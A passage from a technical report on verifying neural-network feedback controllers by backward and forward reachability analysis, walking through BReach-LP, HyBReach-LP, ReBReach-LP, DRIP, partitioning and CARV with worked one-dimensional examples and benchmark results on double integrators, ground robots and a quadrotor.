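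Rober and colleagues mistakenly print the objective for the upper limit as a minimum and the one for the lower limit as a maximum. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, the extended version of their paper, has the same error. The pseudocode in both papers is correct, as are the earlier formulas of Everett and colleagues.

The result is sound because none of the three steps removes a state in the backprojection set. Any state from which the policy leads to the target lies in the backreachable box, so the bounds from step 2 hold there. The state and the policy's actual output together therefore satisfy every constraint in step 3.

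The cart shows why step 3 repeats the equations of motion instead of relying on the box. Suppose the obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, and the commanded acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1. Solving the equations backwards gives

v = v' − u and p = p' − v' + u/2,

so the backreachable box has positions from 3.75 to 5.75 and velocities from −1.25 to 1.25. But a cart at 3.75 can reach the obstacle only if it is moving at 1.25. If it is moving at −1.25, it ends the step at position 3 or lower whatever the controller does. The box includes this state anyway, and the constraint on the next state removes it again in step 3.

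### What the control limits must satisfy

The controller's output must stay within the limits in step 1. If the network's raw output can exceed them and nothing clips it, the backreachable box may leave out states that reach the obstacle. If the actuator enforces the limits, the clipping layers from the previous section solve this problem.

Control limits that are correct but wider than necessary produce a large backreachable box, which leads to loose bounds on the policy. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* makes this its main criticism of the method, because tight limits are often hard to obtain. FABRIC instead starts from the system's whole operating region and shrinks it repeatedly, using a procedure adapted from DRIP.

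Sometimes the limits aren't enough to give a finite box. For example, if x' = u, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so every state is backreachable as long as at least one permitted control input lies in the target. The extended paper therefore also restricts x to an operating region that the engineer specifies. This restriction can be useful even when the box is finite. The engineer may know that the vehicle never exceeds a certain speed, and without a speed limit the analysis would include states in which the vehicle is far away but fast enough to reach the target.

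### The first backward pass in the example

In the one-dimensional example, the obstacle is the interval [−0.5, 0.5] and the control limits are −1 and 1. The policy's output always lies between −1 and 0, so clipping never changes it.

The true backprojection set is the interval [0.5, 1.5]. States below −1 stay where they are and states from −1 to 0 move to −1, so they all miss the obstacle. Positive states move one unit to the left, so they hit the obstacle exactly when they start in that interval.

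Step 1 uses x = x' − u, with x' between −0.5 and 0.5 and u between −1 and 1, so the backreachable box is [−1.5, 1.5].

In step 2, both neurons are unstable over this box, and their upper lines are

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.75 and h₂ ≤ 5(x + 1.5)/6.

The LP bounds on the control input are −1.25 and 0.25. CROWN's own slope rule chooses a lower slope of 1 for both neurons and gives the affine bounds

x/6 − 1.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25.

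With the constant constraint, step 3 gives states from −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75 to 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, and the backreachable box cuts this interval to [−0.75, 1.5].

With the affine constraint, the next state lies between a lower bound of 7x/6 − 1.25 and an upper bound of 0.5x − 0.25. Some permitted control input drives the state into the obstacle only if the upper bound is at least −0.5 and the lower bound is at most 0.5, which means −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5.

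| Constraint on u | States that might hit the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Control limits only | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| LP bounds | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| Affine, with CROWN's own slopes | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Full LP encoding | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| The policy itself | [0.5, 1.5] |

A starting set of [−2, −0.6] passes the check with the affine constraint but fails with the constant one. The affine result still includes states from −0.5 to 0.5 that the policy moves away from the obstacle. These states are already inside the obstacle, so they can't cause a false alarm at this step, but they enlarge the target for the next step.

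The full LP encoding was exact for the forward step, where only the ends of the box mattered, but it gives a backward set twice as wide as the true one. The left end of the backward set lies well inside the box, where the relaxation is loose. At x = −0.5, the relaxed first neuron can output 0.5 when the real one outputs 0, which is just enough to move the next state from −1 to the edge of the obstacle.

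In the same example, overly wide control limits make the bounds looser. If the limits are −10 and 10, the policy is unchanged, but the backreachable box becomes [−10.5, 10.5] and the affine constraint gives [−9.5, 4.3]. Limits that are too narrow are worse, because the analysis can miss states that lead to the obstacle. If the engineer assumes limits of −0.5 and 0.5 but nothing enforces them, the backreachable box is [−1, 1]. This box omits the states between 1 and 1.5, all of which the real system drives into the obstacle.

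### Obstacles need "some", goals need "every"

Step 3 keeps a state if *some* control input within the bounds leads to the target. The resulting set over-approximates the backprojection set. This is the right choice for an obstacle because the result includes every dangerous state.

If the target is a goal, the analysis must keep a state only if *every* control input within the bounds leads to the target. The policy's actual output is one of those inputs, so the policy reaches the goal from every state kept. These states form an under-approximation, a set that lies entirely inside the true set of states from which the policy reaches the goal. An over-approximation can't give this guarantee, since it may contain states from which the policy misses the goal.

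Everett and colleagues compute it without linear programs after step 1. For each coordinate of the next state, they take the worst control input in each direction, as in the forward step, and require that coordinate to stay within the goal's limits. This gives linear inequalities in x, which define a polytope.

Suppose [−0.5, 0.5] in the example is a goal. The inequalities are

7x/6 − 1.25 ≥ −0.5 and 0.5x − 0.25 ≤ 0.5,

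which give x between about 0.64 and 1.5. The true set, [0.5, 1.5], lies between the two approximations:

[0.64, 1.5] ⊂ [0.5, 1.5] ⊂ [−0.5, 1.5].

With the constant constraint, the under-approximation is empty. The LP bounds let u vary by 1.5, but the goal is only 1 wide, so from any state some permitted control input misses the goal. Loose bounds therefore enlarge an over-approximation and shrink an under-approximation, possibly until it is empty.

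Everett and colleagues encountered this on the double integrator. They split a target region into a grid of cells and computed an under-approximation for each. With a 2 × 2 grid, some cells gave an empty set, which left clear gaps in the result. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, filled most of the gaps. To check the computed sets, they simulated one step from states sampled in them, and every sample landed in the target.

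Another approach is to guess a box and test it with forward analysis. One of the algorithms in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* shrinks the over-approximation towards its centre until a forward step proves that the whole box lands in the goal. The paper notes that the best inner box may have a different centre. The algorithm fails in the example because the centre of [−0.5, 1.5] is 0.5, which is on the edge of the true set, so every box around it contains states that miss the goal. A second algorithm avoids this by sampling states, keeping those that reach the goal, and fitting a box among them before the forward test.

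Disturbances such as wind add another choice between "some" and "every", because the same state may reach the target under one disturbance and miss it under another. The FABRIC paper distinguishes states that *may* reach the target from states that *must*. Avoiding an obstacle requires an over-approximation of the first set, and reaching a goal requires an under-approximation of the second.

### Going back several steps

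Rober and colleagues call the basic multi-step algorithm BReach-LP. It encloses the result of one backward step in a box, uses that box as the next target, and repeats. As in forward analysis, the corners of each box cause a wrapping effect.

Their second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, first runs BReach-LP and then goes over all but the first backward step again, with two improvements:

- The linear program for a state several steps before the obstacle includes all the later steps as well. The state must lead through the later boxes and into the obstacle itself, using a control input within the policy's bounds at every step.
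- It bounds the policy over the box that BReach-LP found for that step, which is smaller than the backreachable box.

HyBReach-LP, from the extended paper, includes the later steps in the linear programs from the start, so it doesn't need a second run. The drawback is that it has to bound the policy at the current step over the backreachable box, since no smaller box is available yet.

In the one-dimensional example, the states that hit the obstacle [−0.5, 0.5] after exactly two steps are those in [1.5, 2.5].

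BReach-LP takes [−0.5, 1.5] as its new target. The backreachable box is [−1.5, 2.5], and CROWN's slopes give an upper bound of −0.375x − 0.0625 on u. The next state is then at most 0.625x − 0.0625, which is below −0.5 when x < −0.7, so the result is [−0.7, 2.5].

HyBReach-LP also requires the intermediate state to be able to hit the obstacle, and it bounds the policy for that second move over [−0.5, 1.5]. The second neuron is always on in this box, so the bounds tighten to

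−1 ≤ u ≤ −0.25x − 0.625,

and only intermediate states of at least 0.17 can still hit the obstacle. The condition on the earlier state becomes 0.625x − 0.0625 ≥ 0.17, which gives x ≥ 0.37.

ReBReach-LP adds the smaller box for the earlier state. Over [−0.7, 2.5], the second neuron is again always on, and the lower limit rises to 0.79.

| Algorithm | States two steps before the obstacle |
|---|---|
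| BReach-LP | [−0.7, 2.5] |
| HyBReach-LP | [0.37, 2.5] |
| ReBReach-LP | [0.79, 2.5] |
| True set | [1.5, 2.5] |

With one state variable, each set is an interval and enclosing it in a box adds no error, so the whole improvement here comes from better bounds on the policy. With two or more state variables, the joint programs also remove some of the error from enclosing each set in a box.

All three algorithms can split the backreachable box into smaller boxes and bound the policy on each one. With n state coordinates, r smaller boxes per step and τ steps, the papers give these counts:

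| Algorithm | Linear programs | With n = 2, r = 16, τ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 2nrτ | 576 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2nrτ | 576 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2nr(2τ − 1) | 1,088 |

The counts leave out the 2nτ programs for the backreachable boxes, which add 36 here. They also don't account for differences in program size, which grows with each step in HyBReach-LP but stays the same in BReach-LP. For a fixed r, the count is proportional to the number of coordinates. But cutting each coordinate into four parts gives 16 boxes with two coordinates and 4,096 with six, so a uniform grid soon becomes impractical. The extended paper replaces the grid with guided partitioning, which splits only where this can improve the result.

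### How tight the sets are in practice

The extended paper compares the three algorithms on the double integrator, using the same small policy and error measure that Everett and colleagues used for forward analysis. An error of 0 would mean the smallest possible box.

| Algorithm | Original time | Time with faster implementation | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1.540 s | 0.855 s | 24.5 |
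| HyBReach-LP | 2.243 s | 0.838 s | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.410 s | 1.425 s | 2.97 |

An error of 24.5 means the box has more than 25 times the necessary area. ReBReach-LP cuts the error by 88%. HyBReach-LP achieves most of that improvement and, in the faster implementation, takes no longer than BReach-LP, so the paper recommends it as the default. The faster implementation sets up the linear programs more efficiently and skips any that can't enlarge the box found so far.

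Even with an error of 2.97, the box has about four times the necessary area, which can be enough to cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues, who computed the pendulum's exact sets, also tested BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP on a double integrator with a different policy. They used the same obstacle as in the cart calculation above (positions from 4.5 to 5) and starting positions from −1.25 to 0.25. With the default settings, both algorithms found an overlap with the starting set within five steps, but the exact backprojection sets don't overlap it, so the system is safe.

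The exact method represents each set as a union of polytopes, using a binary variable for each ReLU. Writing down all five sets took 0.007 seconds, because this stage only assembles matrices. Solving the mixed-integer program that checks for an overlap with the starting set took longer, 0.56 seconds over the five steps. That is a good result for a policy with 15 hidden neurons. But each step adds 17 binary variables, one for each hidden neuron and one for each of the two neurons that clip the output, so five steps already require 85.

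A union of several simpler sets is a compromise between one box and the exact set. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) describe the single box per time step as a weakness of Rober and colleagues' method, and name INVPROP and PREMAP as later methods that use unions of convex sets. Their method computes an over-approximation and an under-approximation in the same run, so the gap between them shows how much uncertainty remains. It works for networks with polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't apply directly to a ReLU controller.

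### When backward analysis succeeds and forward analysis fails

Backward analysis is most clearly useful when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Rober and colleagues simulated a ground robot with its position in the plane as the state and its velocity as the control input, so its next position is x' = x + u. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. They trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of ten neurons each to imitate a hand-written rule that steers around the obstacle.

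When the robot starts about five units to the left of the obstacle and slightly above its centre line, every trajectory passes above the obstacle. The forward sets stay small, and Reach-LP proves the robot is safe.

They then centred the starting square on the line, at (−5, 0), with half a unit on each side. From there, some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below. Each forward set is a single box that must contain both groups, so it also covers the space between them, where the obstacle is. Reach-LP finishes in 0.5 seconds but can't certify safety.

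Better bounds on the policy wouldn't fix this. Once the robot may be directly above or directly below the obstacle, any convex shape that contains both positions also contains part of the obstacle. Splitting the starting square helps only if the cut follows the boundary between the states from which the robot goes up and those from which it goes down. The policy learned this boundary from data, so it needn't be straight, and any small box that crosses it has the same problem as the full square.

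Backward analysis avoids the split because it starts from the obstacle. The policy steers away from the obstacle, so few states lead to it, and the computed sets stay close to it and far from the starting square. HyBReach-LP certifies safety in 2.0 seconds with 12 smaller boxes per step, compared with 2.35 seconds and 16 boxes for BReach-LP in the earlier paper.

Backward analysis has an advantage in the robot example because the starting set leads to two very different groups of later states, while the set of states that lead to the obstacle is small and simple. The advantage doesn't hold in general, since in a system where many different states lead to the same bad region, the backward sets would be the harder ones to bound. The backward step is also harder than the forward step, because the earlier states are unknown and the policy's bounds must cover the whole backreachable box.

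*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines forward and backward analysis. It uses forward analysis for at least three quarters of the time steps and backward analysis for the rest, because a backward step usually takes more computation. The system is safe if no forward set touches the obstacle and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets.

### A policy with a deliberate fault

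Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty policy, because a verifier that always reported "safe" would have passed the robot test. They changed the training data so that the policy steered the robot towards the obstacle from states along a diagonal line. The fifth and sixth backward sets then overlapped the starting set, so ReBReach-LP did not certify the policy. In simulation, the robot reached the obstacle after six seconds.

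An overlap alone would not have shown that the policy was faulty, since the false alarm on the double integrator was also an overlap. But the engineer can simulate the system from the starting states in the overlap, and a single collision would prove that the policy is faulty.

### When one backward step is enough

A backward analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps, but it can stop early if the linear programs for some step are infeasible. In that case, no state leads to the obstacle in that many steps, and therefore none does in any larger number, even beyond the fixed number.

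The other condition is that the first backward set lies entirely inside the obstacle. Every state that reaches the obstacle in one step is then already in it. A system that starts outside is therefore still outside after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* proves this and calls the obstacle an invariant set, although in forward time the invariant set is the region outside the obstacle. The condition held in the paper's quadrotor test, so a single backward step was enough.

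The paper also proves a more general version. If the computed set for some step lies inside the exact set for a step closer to the collision, then all earlier backprojection sets lie within the sets already found. The containing set must be exact, so the version with the obstacle is more practical, because the obstacle is always known exactly.

The one-dimensional example from the start of the report meets the condition. Its obstacle is [−4, −2.5] and its starting set is [−2, 2]. Forward analysis with the LP bounds could not prove safety because its boxes kept growing to the left. With control limits of −1 and 1, the backreachable box for this obstacle is [−5, −1.5]. Both neurons are off throughout this box, so the policy outputs exactly 0 and the backward set is [−4, −2.5], the obstacle itself. One backward step therefore proves that the system never enters the obstacle from outside.

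If the linear programs also restrict x to an operating region, the conclusion holds only while the system stays in that region.

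## Making the bounds tighter: smaller boxes and repeated refinement

Bounds on the policy are often loose because the box is too large. Partitioning cuts the box into pieces and bounds the policy on each piece. Refinement uses the set found by one analysis as a smaller box for the next.

### Why smaller boxes help

A smaller box narrows the range of every neuron's input. Some unstable neurons become always on or always off, which makes their constraints exact. For neurons that stay unstable, the triangle gets thinner. Its largest error is −lm/(m − l), so halving both l and m halves the error.

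In the one-dimensional example, the LP bounds over [−2, 2] are −1.5 and 0.5, while the policy's true range is −1 to 0. We can tighten the bounds by cutting the box at 0. On [0, 2] both neurons are always on, so the policy outputs exactly −1. On [−2, 0] the first neuron is always off, and the LP bounds are −1 and 0, so the two pieces together give the true range.

Partitioning also allows different limits on u in different pieces, so the control constraints can vary with the state even when they are constant within each piece. The true set of next states is [−2, 1].

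| Pieces | Next states with constant constraints |
|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [−3.5, 2.5] |
| [−2, 0] and [0, 2] | [−3, 1] |
| [−2, −1], [−1, 0] and [0, 2] | [−2, 1] |

An LP bound over a piece is never looser than the bound over the whole box, because the triangle for a shorter interval lies inside the triangle for a longer one. CROWN's slope rule doesn't guarantee this, as the alternating boxes in the forward analysis showed. However, bounds for the whole box remain valid on every piece, so the software can keep both and use the tighter one. Akinwande and colleagues similarly prove that, for the enclosures they use with nonlinear systems, relaxing the pieces separately is never looser than relaxing the whole region.

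### The cost of a uniform grid

Halving the width of every cell in a uniform grid over n state coordinates multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. With six coordinates, halving the error at each neuron that is still unstable takes 64 times as many cells.

Much of this work is wasted. With two state coordinates, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, which can cross at most 199 cells of a 100 × 100 grid. In the other cells, at least 9,801 of them, the neuron's constraint is already exact, so cutting those cells further does not improve it.

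### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set into 16 boxes cut Reach-LP's error on the double integrator from 1,590 to 34. Everett and colleagues run all the time steps for each box separately, then take the union of the resulting sets at each step. The running time is almost exactly proportional to the number of boxes. For two seconds of the quadrotor's flight, the closed-form version took 0.110 seconds with one box, 0.432 with four and 1.738 with 16.

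Keeping the pieces separate also reduces the wrapping effect. For the cart with the exact policy u = −0.5p − v, splitting the starting box into a 4 × 4 grid shrinks the stepwise position bounds after three steps from ±0.5 to about ±0.17 around their centre.

Everett and colleagues also describe a greedy partitioner that uses simulations to decide where to cut:

1. Simulate the system from random starting states and draw a box around the simulated states at each time step.
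2. Run the reachability analysis on the whole starting set.
3. Choose the piece whose reachable set extends furthest beyond the simulated box at the last step. Cut it in half and analyse both halves.
4. Repeat until the time or the permitted number of analyses runs out.

The partitioner doesn't split a piece further if the piece's sets lie inside the simulated boxes at every step. Any box around the full reachable set must contain the simulated states, so splitting that piece couldn't make the box smaller.

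Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, cut boxes in a similar way but don't relax the network's neurons for each piece. They first use a semidefinite program to compute a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the next state can change in a given direction as the current state changes. Over a piece, the next state in that direction differs from its value at the piece's centre by at most L times half the piece's diagonal, so each new piece needs only one run of the network.

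In the one-dimensional example, L = 1. The centre of [−2, 2] is 0, which moves to −1, so the next state lies in [−3, 1]. Cutting the box at 0 gives [−2, 0] for the left piece and [−1, 1] for the right piece, and their union is the exact range of next states. The method also drops pieces that can't affect the bound it is computing. For example, the state −1.5 stays at −1.5, so the right piece, whose next states are all at least −1, can't produce the minimum.

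Entesari and colleagues can bound each step to any chosen accuracy. For five steps of the double integrator, an accuracy of 0.1 took 0.99 seconds and about 1,100 branches, while an accuracy of 0.001 took 1.52 seconds and 8,800 branches. A network trained to have a smaller Lipschitz constant needed 2,900 branches for the finer accuracy. They recommend splitting the input box when there are few inputs and the set is large. With many inputs, splitting neurons into on and off cases can be more efficient.

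Another way to tighten the bounds is to rotate each box to line up with the main directions of simulated states. This fits slanted sets better without adding facets.

### Guided partitioning in backward analysis

A backward analysis splits the backreachable box, which can be much larger than the backprojection set inside it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* proposes a guided method that concentrates on the parts that might shrink the result:

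1. Sample random states in the backreachable box, simulate them, and draw a box Q around those that reach the target.
2. Cut the backreachable box so that all these successful samples fall on the same side.
3. Check whether the linear program for each new piece has a solution. If it is infeasible, no state in that piece leads to the target, so the piece needs no more cuts.
4. Take the piece furthest from Q and cut it again. If it contains successful samples, keep them together, and otherwise cut it in half.
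5. Stop when the number of pieces reaches a budget r, or when the furthest piece is infeasible or smaller than a minimum volume.

There is no reason to cut inside Q, because the final box contains every state leading to the target and therefore contains Q however tight the bounds are. The paper justifies this by calling Q an under-approximation of the backprojection set. That isn't quite right, because a box around successful samples may also include states that miss the target, but the conclusion still holds because Q lies inside the final box.

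The samples affect only where the backreachable box is cut. The pieces always cover the whole box, so an unlucky sample can make the result looser or slower to compute but never unsound.

In the one-dimensional example with the obstacle [−0.5, 0.5], the backreachable box is [−1.5, 1.5] and the true backprojection set is [0.5, 1.5]. Suppose the lowest successful sample is 0.52, so the method cuts the box there. In the right piece, both neurons are always on and every state hits the obstacle. In the left piece, CROWN's slopes give an upper bound on the next state of about 0.257x − 0.614, which reaches the obstacle only if x is at least 0.44. One cut tightens the bounds from [−0.5, 1.5] to [0.44, 1.5].

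A uniform cut at 0 would do even better here and give the exact set, because the first neuron happens to switch at 0. Guided cuts are more useful when there are more coordinates. In six dimensions, 12 cuts, one for each side of Q, can separate Q from the rest of the backreachable box, while cutting every coordinate into only three parts gives 729 cells.

The software can save more time by skipping linear programs that can't change the result, which for each time step is one box around the contributions of all the pieces. If a piece's upper limit on a coordinate is no higher than the box's limit so far, maximising that coordinate over the piece can't enlarge the box.

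### The quadrotor test

The paper reports these improvements for a quadrotor with six state variables and a policy with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The task was to prove that the quadrotor would avoid an obstacle centred five units from its starting set. A uniform grid needed at least five parts per coordinate, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Guided partitioning succeeded with a budget of 750 pieces. All the versions in the table used HyBReach-LP.

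| Version | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| Uniform grid, faster set-up of the linear programs | 2,064 s |
| The same, also skipping linear programs that can't change the answer | 1,365 s |
| Guided partitioning with both improvements | 28 s |

The implementation improvements made the uniform grid almost three times faster, and guided partitioning then made the analysis another 49 times faster. If no linear programs are skipped, the uniform grid requires solving 187,500 per time step, compared with 9,000 for the guided method.

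This is a single scenario, in which the policy steers away from the obstacle and few states lead to it. If dangerous states were spread throughout the backreachable box, Q would fill most of the box and leave little to cut away.

### The error that smaller pieces can't remove

On the double integrator, a 100 × 100 grid gave the lowest error found by partitioning, which was still not zero. The guided method reached this error in about two seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached it after five seconds.

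The paper traces the remaining error to the boxes around the sets nearer the obstacle. HyBReach-LP partitions only the time step it is currently computing. It then encloses the result in one box and computes a single pair of affine bounds over that box to use for earlier time steps. The true sets are slanted, so the boxes include corners from which the policy doesn't lead to the obstacle. The linear program can find a path through these corners using control inputs that the affine bounds allow but the policy would never output.

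The paper plots two such paths, which start in the fifth backward set and reach the target without staying in the true sets. Splitting the current step into more cells can't rule out these paths, because every step nearer the obstacle still has only one box and one pair of affine bounds. The paper therefore suggests shapes that fit the true sets better.

### Bounding the policy again over the result

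DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes), by Everett and colleagues, addresses both the large initial box and the poor fit of boxes. The refinement loop starts with the backreachable box, bounds the system over it and computes the states that might reach the target. It then repeats these steps, each time over the smaller set it has just computed.

It is sound to bound the policy over a set that came from earlier bounds on the same policy, because the set contains every state from which the policy leads to the target. Bounds that hold throughout the set therefore also hold at those states. DRIP keeps the old constraints when it adds new ones, so the set cannot grow from one pass to the next.

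In the one-dimensional example with the obstacle [−0.5, 0.5], three passes with CROWN's own slopes give the exact answer.

| Pass | Box used to bound the policy | Bounds on u | States that might hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | x/6 − 1.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25 | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1.5] | −1 ≤ u ≤ −0.25x − 0.625 | [1/6, 1.5] |
| 3 | [1/6, 1.5] | u = −1 | [0.5, 1.5] |

The second pass removes the states below −0.5 from the box, which makes the second neuron always on. The third pass removes the states where the first neuron is off, so no relaxation remains.

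The improvement carries over to the next backward step. With [0.5, 1.5] as the new target, the backreachable box is [−0.5, 2.5]. One pass tightens this to [1.3, 2.5], and a second tightens it to [1.5, 2.5], which is again exact. ReBReach-LP, the tightest of the earlier algorithms, gave [0.79, 2.5].

Refinement can also fail to tighten the bounds. If the obstacle is [−1.5, −0.5] instead, the backreachable box is [−2.5, 0.5] and the true set is [−1.5, 0.5]. With CROWN's slopes, the first pass can't rule out any state in the box, so every later pass starts from the same box and gives the same result. Splitting the box at −1 recovers the true set. Both neurons are always off in the left piece, where the analysis finds only [−1.5, −1], and every state in the right piece hits the obstacle. Everett and colleagues note that an engineer can combine refinement with partitioning.

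### Polytopes in place of boxes

The other part of DRIP describes backprojection sets as polytopes instead of boxes. Suppose one facet of the target requires ax' ≤ b. Back-substitution through the closed loop gives an affine lower bound on ax':

Mx + n ≤ ax'

A state can reach the target only if this lower bound is at most b, so it must satisfy

Mx ≤ b − n.

Each facet of the target therefore gives one inequality for the earlier states. These inequalities, together with the constraints from previous passes, define the new polytope. The calculation doesn't need a linear program, and the engineer doesn't have to choose facet directions because the target determines them.

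The cart with the exact policy u = −0.5p − v shows the difference. Suppose the obstacle covers positions from 0.5 to 0.75 and velocities from −0.5 to −0.25. The facets of the obstacle give

0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 1 − 1.5p ≤ v ≤ 1.5 − 1.5p,

which is exactly the set of states that hit it. The smallest box around this slanted set has 2.5 times its area, and a stepwise analysis with boxes would use all of that area as the next target.

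To benefit fully from a polytope, the next pass must also bound the network over the polytope instead of a box around it. DRIP does this by writing each point in the polytope as a weighted average of the vertices (corners), with non-negative weights that sum to 1. It treats these weights as the network's input and adds a linear layer in front that converts them into the state. An affine function of the state has its minimum and maximum over the polytope at vertices, so DRIP can find them by comparing the function's values there. Back-substitution stops before the added layer, so the final bounds are still functions of x.

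For example, take a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. Over the box around the triangle, the input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the neuron is unstable. At the triangle's vertices, the input is −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the neuron is off throughout the triangle.

Li and colleagues describe boxes and polytopes as the typical input sets for auto-LiRPA, the bounding library used with α,β-CROWN.

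### How quickly polytopes grow

Each pass can add as many facets as the target has, and the polytope left after the last pass becomes the target for the next backward step. With two state variables and five passes per step, the first backward polytope can have 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 facets. The next can have 4 + 5 × 24 = 124, and the fifth can have 15,624. Many of these facets may be redundant, and an implementation can enclose the polytope in a simpler shape, but Everett and colleagues didn't need to simplify it in their tests.

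The number of vertices can grow even faster. A six-dimensional box has 12 facets and 64 vertices, and in the worst case the number of vertices of a six-dimensional polytope grows with the cube of the number of facets. The DRIP-HPoly variant avoids listing the vertices by bounding the network over a box around the polytope, while still keeping the polytope as the result. This gives looser bounds but may suit systems with more state variables.

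### DRIP's results

Everett and colleagues tested DRIP without partitioning on the double integrator, using the same small policy as in the earlier comparisons. At the last backward step, DRIP's error was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, and both took about 0.3 seconds.

BReach-LP is a weak baseline because HyBReach-LP and ReBReach-LP had already reduced its error about fivefold and eightfold, respectively. The DRIP paper doesn't compare DRIP with either method. DRIP's advantage over the best earlier method is probably still large, but well below 371-fold.

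The paper also tested the parts of DRIP separately. With boxes, the refinement loop improved the result for five passes, after which more passes didn't help. Polytopes made the first three backward sets nearly exact, and bounding the network over polytopes tightened the last two.

In a test on the ground robot, Everett and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee by splitting the obstacle into four cells and refining each cell's backward set 15 times. The combined set then lay inside the obstacle, which meets the condition for stopping after one backward step. The robot therefore can't enter the obstacle from any state outside it, however long it runs.

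DRIP assumes linear equations of motion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the refinement loop to nonlinear equations by enclosing each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear surfaces. The paper reports that its backward algorithms significantly outperform earlier methods on a set of benchmarks.

### Refining only where a set hits an obstacle

All of these methods are meant to tighten the reachable sets, but a loose set does no harm if it misses every obstacle. Rober and How (2024) use this fact in CARV, a forward method presented in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, which runs the slower calculations only for sets that appear to violate a safety constraint.

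CARV normally computes one step at a time. If a new set overlaps an obstacle, CARV recomputes it by analysing several steps jointly, starting from an earlier set it has already refined. If no such set is close enough, or the overlap remains, CARV goes back to the starting set and recomputes a chain of sets up to the current one, with each link covering up to k_max steps jointly. If there is still an overlap, the analysis stops without proving safety. Each link still ends in a box, so a larger k_max reduces the wrapping effect but takes more computation per link.

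Rober and How compared CARV with three alternatives on two problems. In the first, a double integrator had to stay within limits on position and velocity for 30 steps. In the second, a robot had to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps of 0.2 seconds each. The robot moves at constant speed, and a policy with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons controls how fast it turns.

| Method | Double integrator | Robot |
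|---|---|---|
| Uniform partitioning | 20.79 s | 540.10 s |
| All steps jointly | 29.42 s | ran out of memory |
| Joint steps on a fixed schedule | 1.77 s, no proof | 9.71 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

For the robot, partitioning needed a 6 × 6 × 18 grid, or 33,696 one-step calculations over the whole run, and used all 32 GB of the computer's memory. The fully joint analysis completed 40 steps in 390 seconds before it ran out of memory. CARV used only one-step calculations until step 35, when a set overlapped the second obstacle and triggered the refinement. (The caption of the paper's robot figure gives CARV's time as 13 seconds instead of 9.32.)

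The fixed schedule ran a joint calculation every ten steps, whether or not an obstacle was nearby. In tests of values from 6 to 24, the fixed schedule proved safety only with an interval of 8, while CARV succeeded with every k_max of at least 8. Rober and How have not proved that a larger k_max always works if a smaller one does.

They also enlarged both obstacles to see how much looseness each method could tolerate. No method that encloses the robot's states in boxes could prove safety if the obstacles' radii grew by more than 0.33.

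| Method | Largest increase in radius with a proof |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, every 8 steps | less than 0.002 |
| Uniform partitioning, 6 × 6 × 18 | 0.11 |
| CARV, k_max = 10 | 0.20 |
| CARV, k_max = 24 | 0.29 |

The comparison with partitioning favours CARV somewhat, because Rober and How found the uniform grid by trial and error and did not test a guided partition. They argue that guided methods can take many iterations to converge. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that partitioning and joint analysis tighten the sets but require more computation than stepwise methods, which supports using them selectively.

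CARV's sets are tight only near the obstacles in the original problem, so moving an obstacle may require a new analysis. CARV also can't handle the earlier case where a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, because joint analysis still encloses both groups of trajectories in one box.

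## Controller bounds on a grid of states and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The analyses so far bound the policy over boxes found during the computation, so each new step needs new bounds. One can instead divide the whole operating region into a fixed grid, bound the policy once on every cell, and reuse those bounds for any starting set, obstacle or number of steps.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, describe a simple version:

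1. Divide the states into small boxes called cells.
2. For each cell, run a network verifier to find every control input that the policy might output there.
3. Compute a region that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the cell with those inputs.
4. List every cell that overlaps this region as a possible successor.

Marking the cells that contain starting states, then their successors, and so on, gives the forward reachable sets. This is sound because the real next state always lies in one of the successors. The marked cells don't have to form a convex shape, so they can cover a robot's possible paths on both sides of an obstacle without necessarily including the space in between.

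However, rounding up to whole cells adds unreachable states at every step. In the one-dimensional example, the policy outputs anything from −1 to 0 on the cell [−1, 0], so the next states might cover [−2, 0], which includes the cell. The analysis can't rule out that the system stays in this cell forever, although the real system moves every state in it to −1.

Cutting the cell into quarters helps only partly. The next states from each quarter lie in [−1.25, −0.75], so the two quarters between −0.5 and 0 no longer lead back to themselves, but the quarter from −1 to −0.75 still does. A finer cut would not change this for the cell next to −1, because the true next state from −1 is −1.

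### The mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer tested the method on the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car must rock back and forth to build speed. The state is the car's position and velocity. The policy, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, chooses between pushing left, pushing right and coasting.

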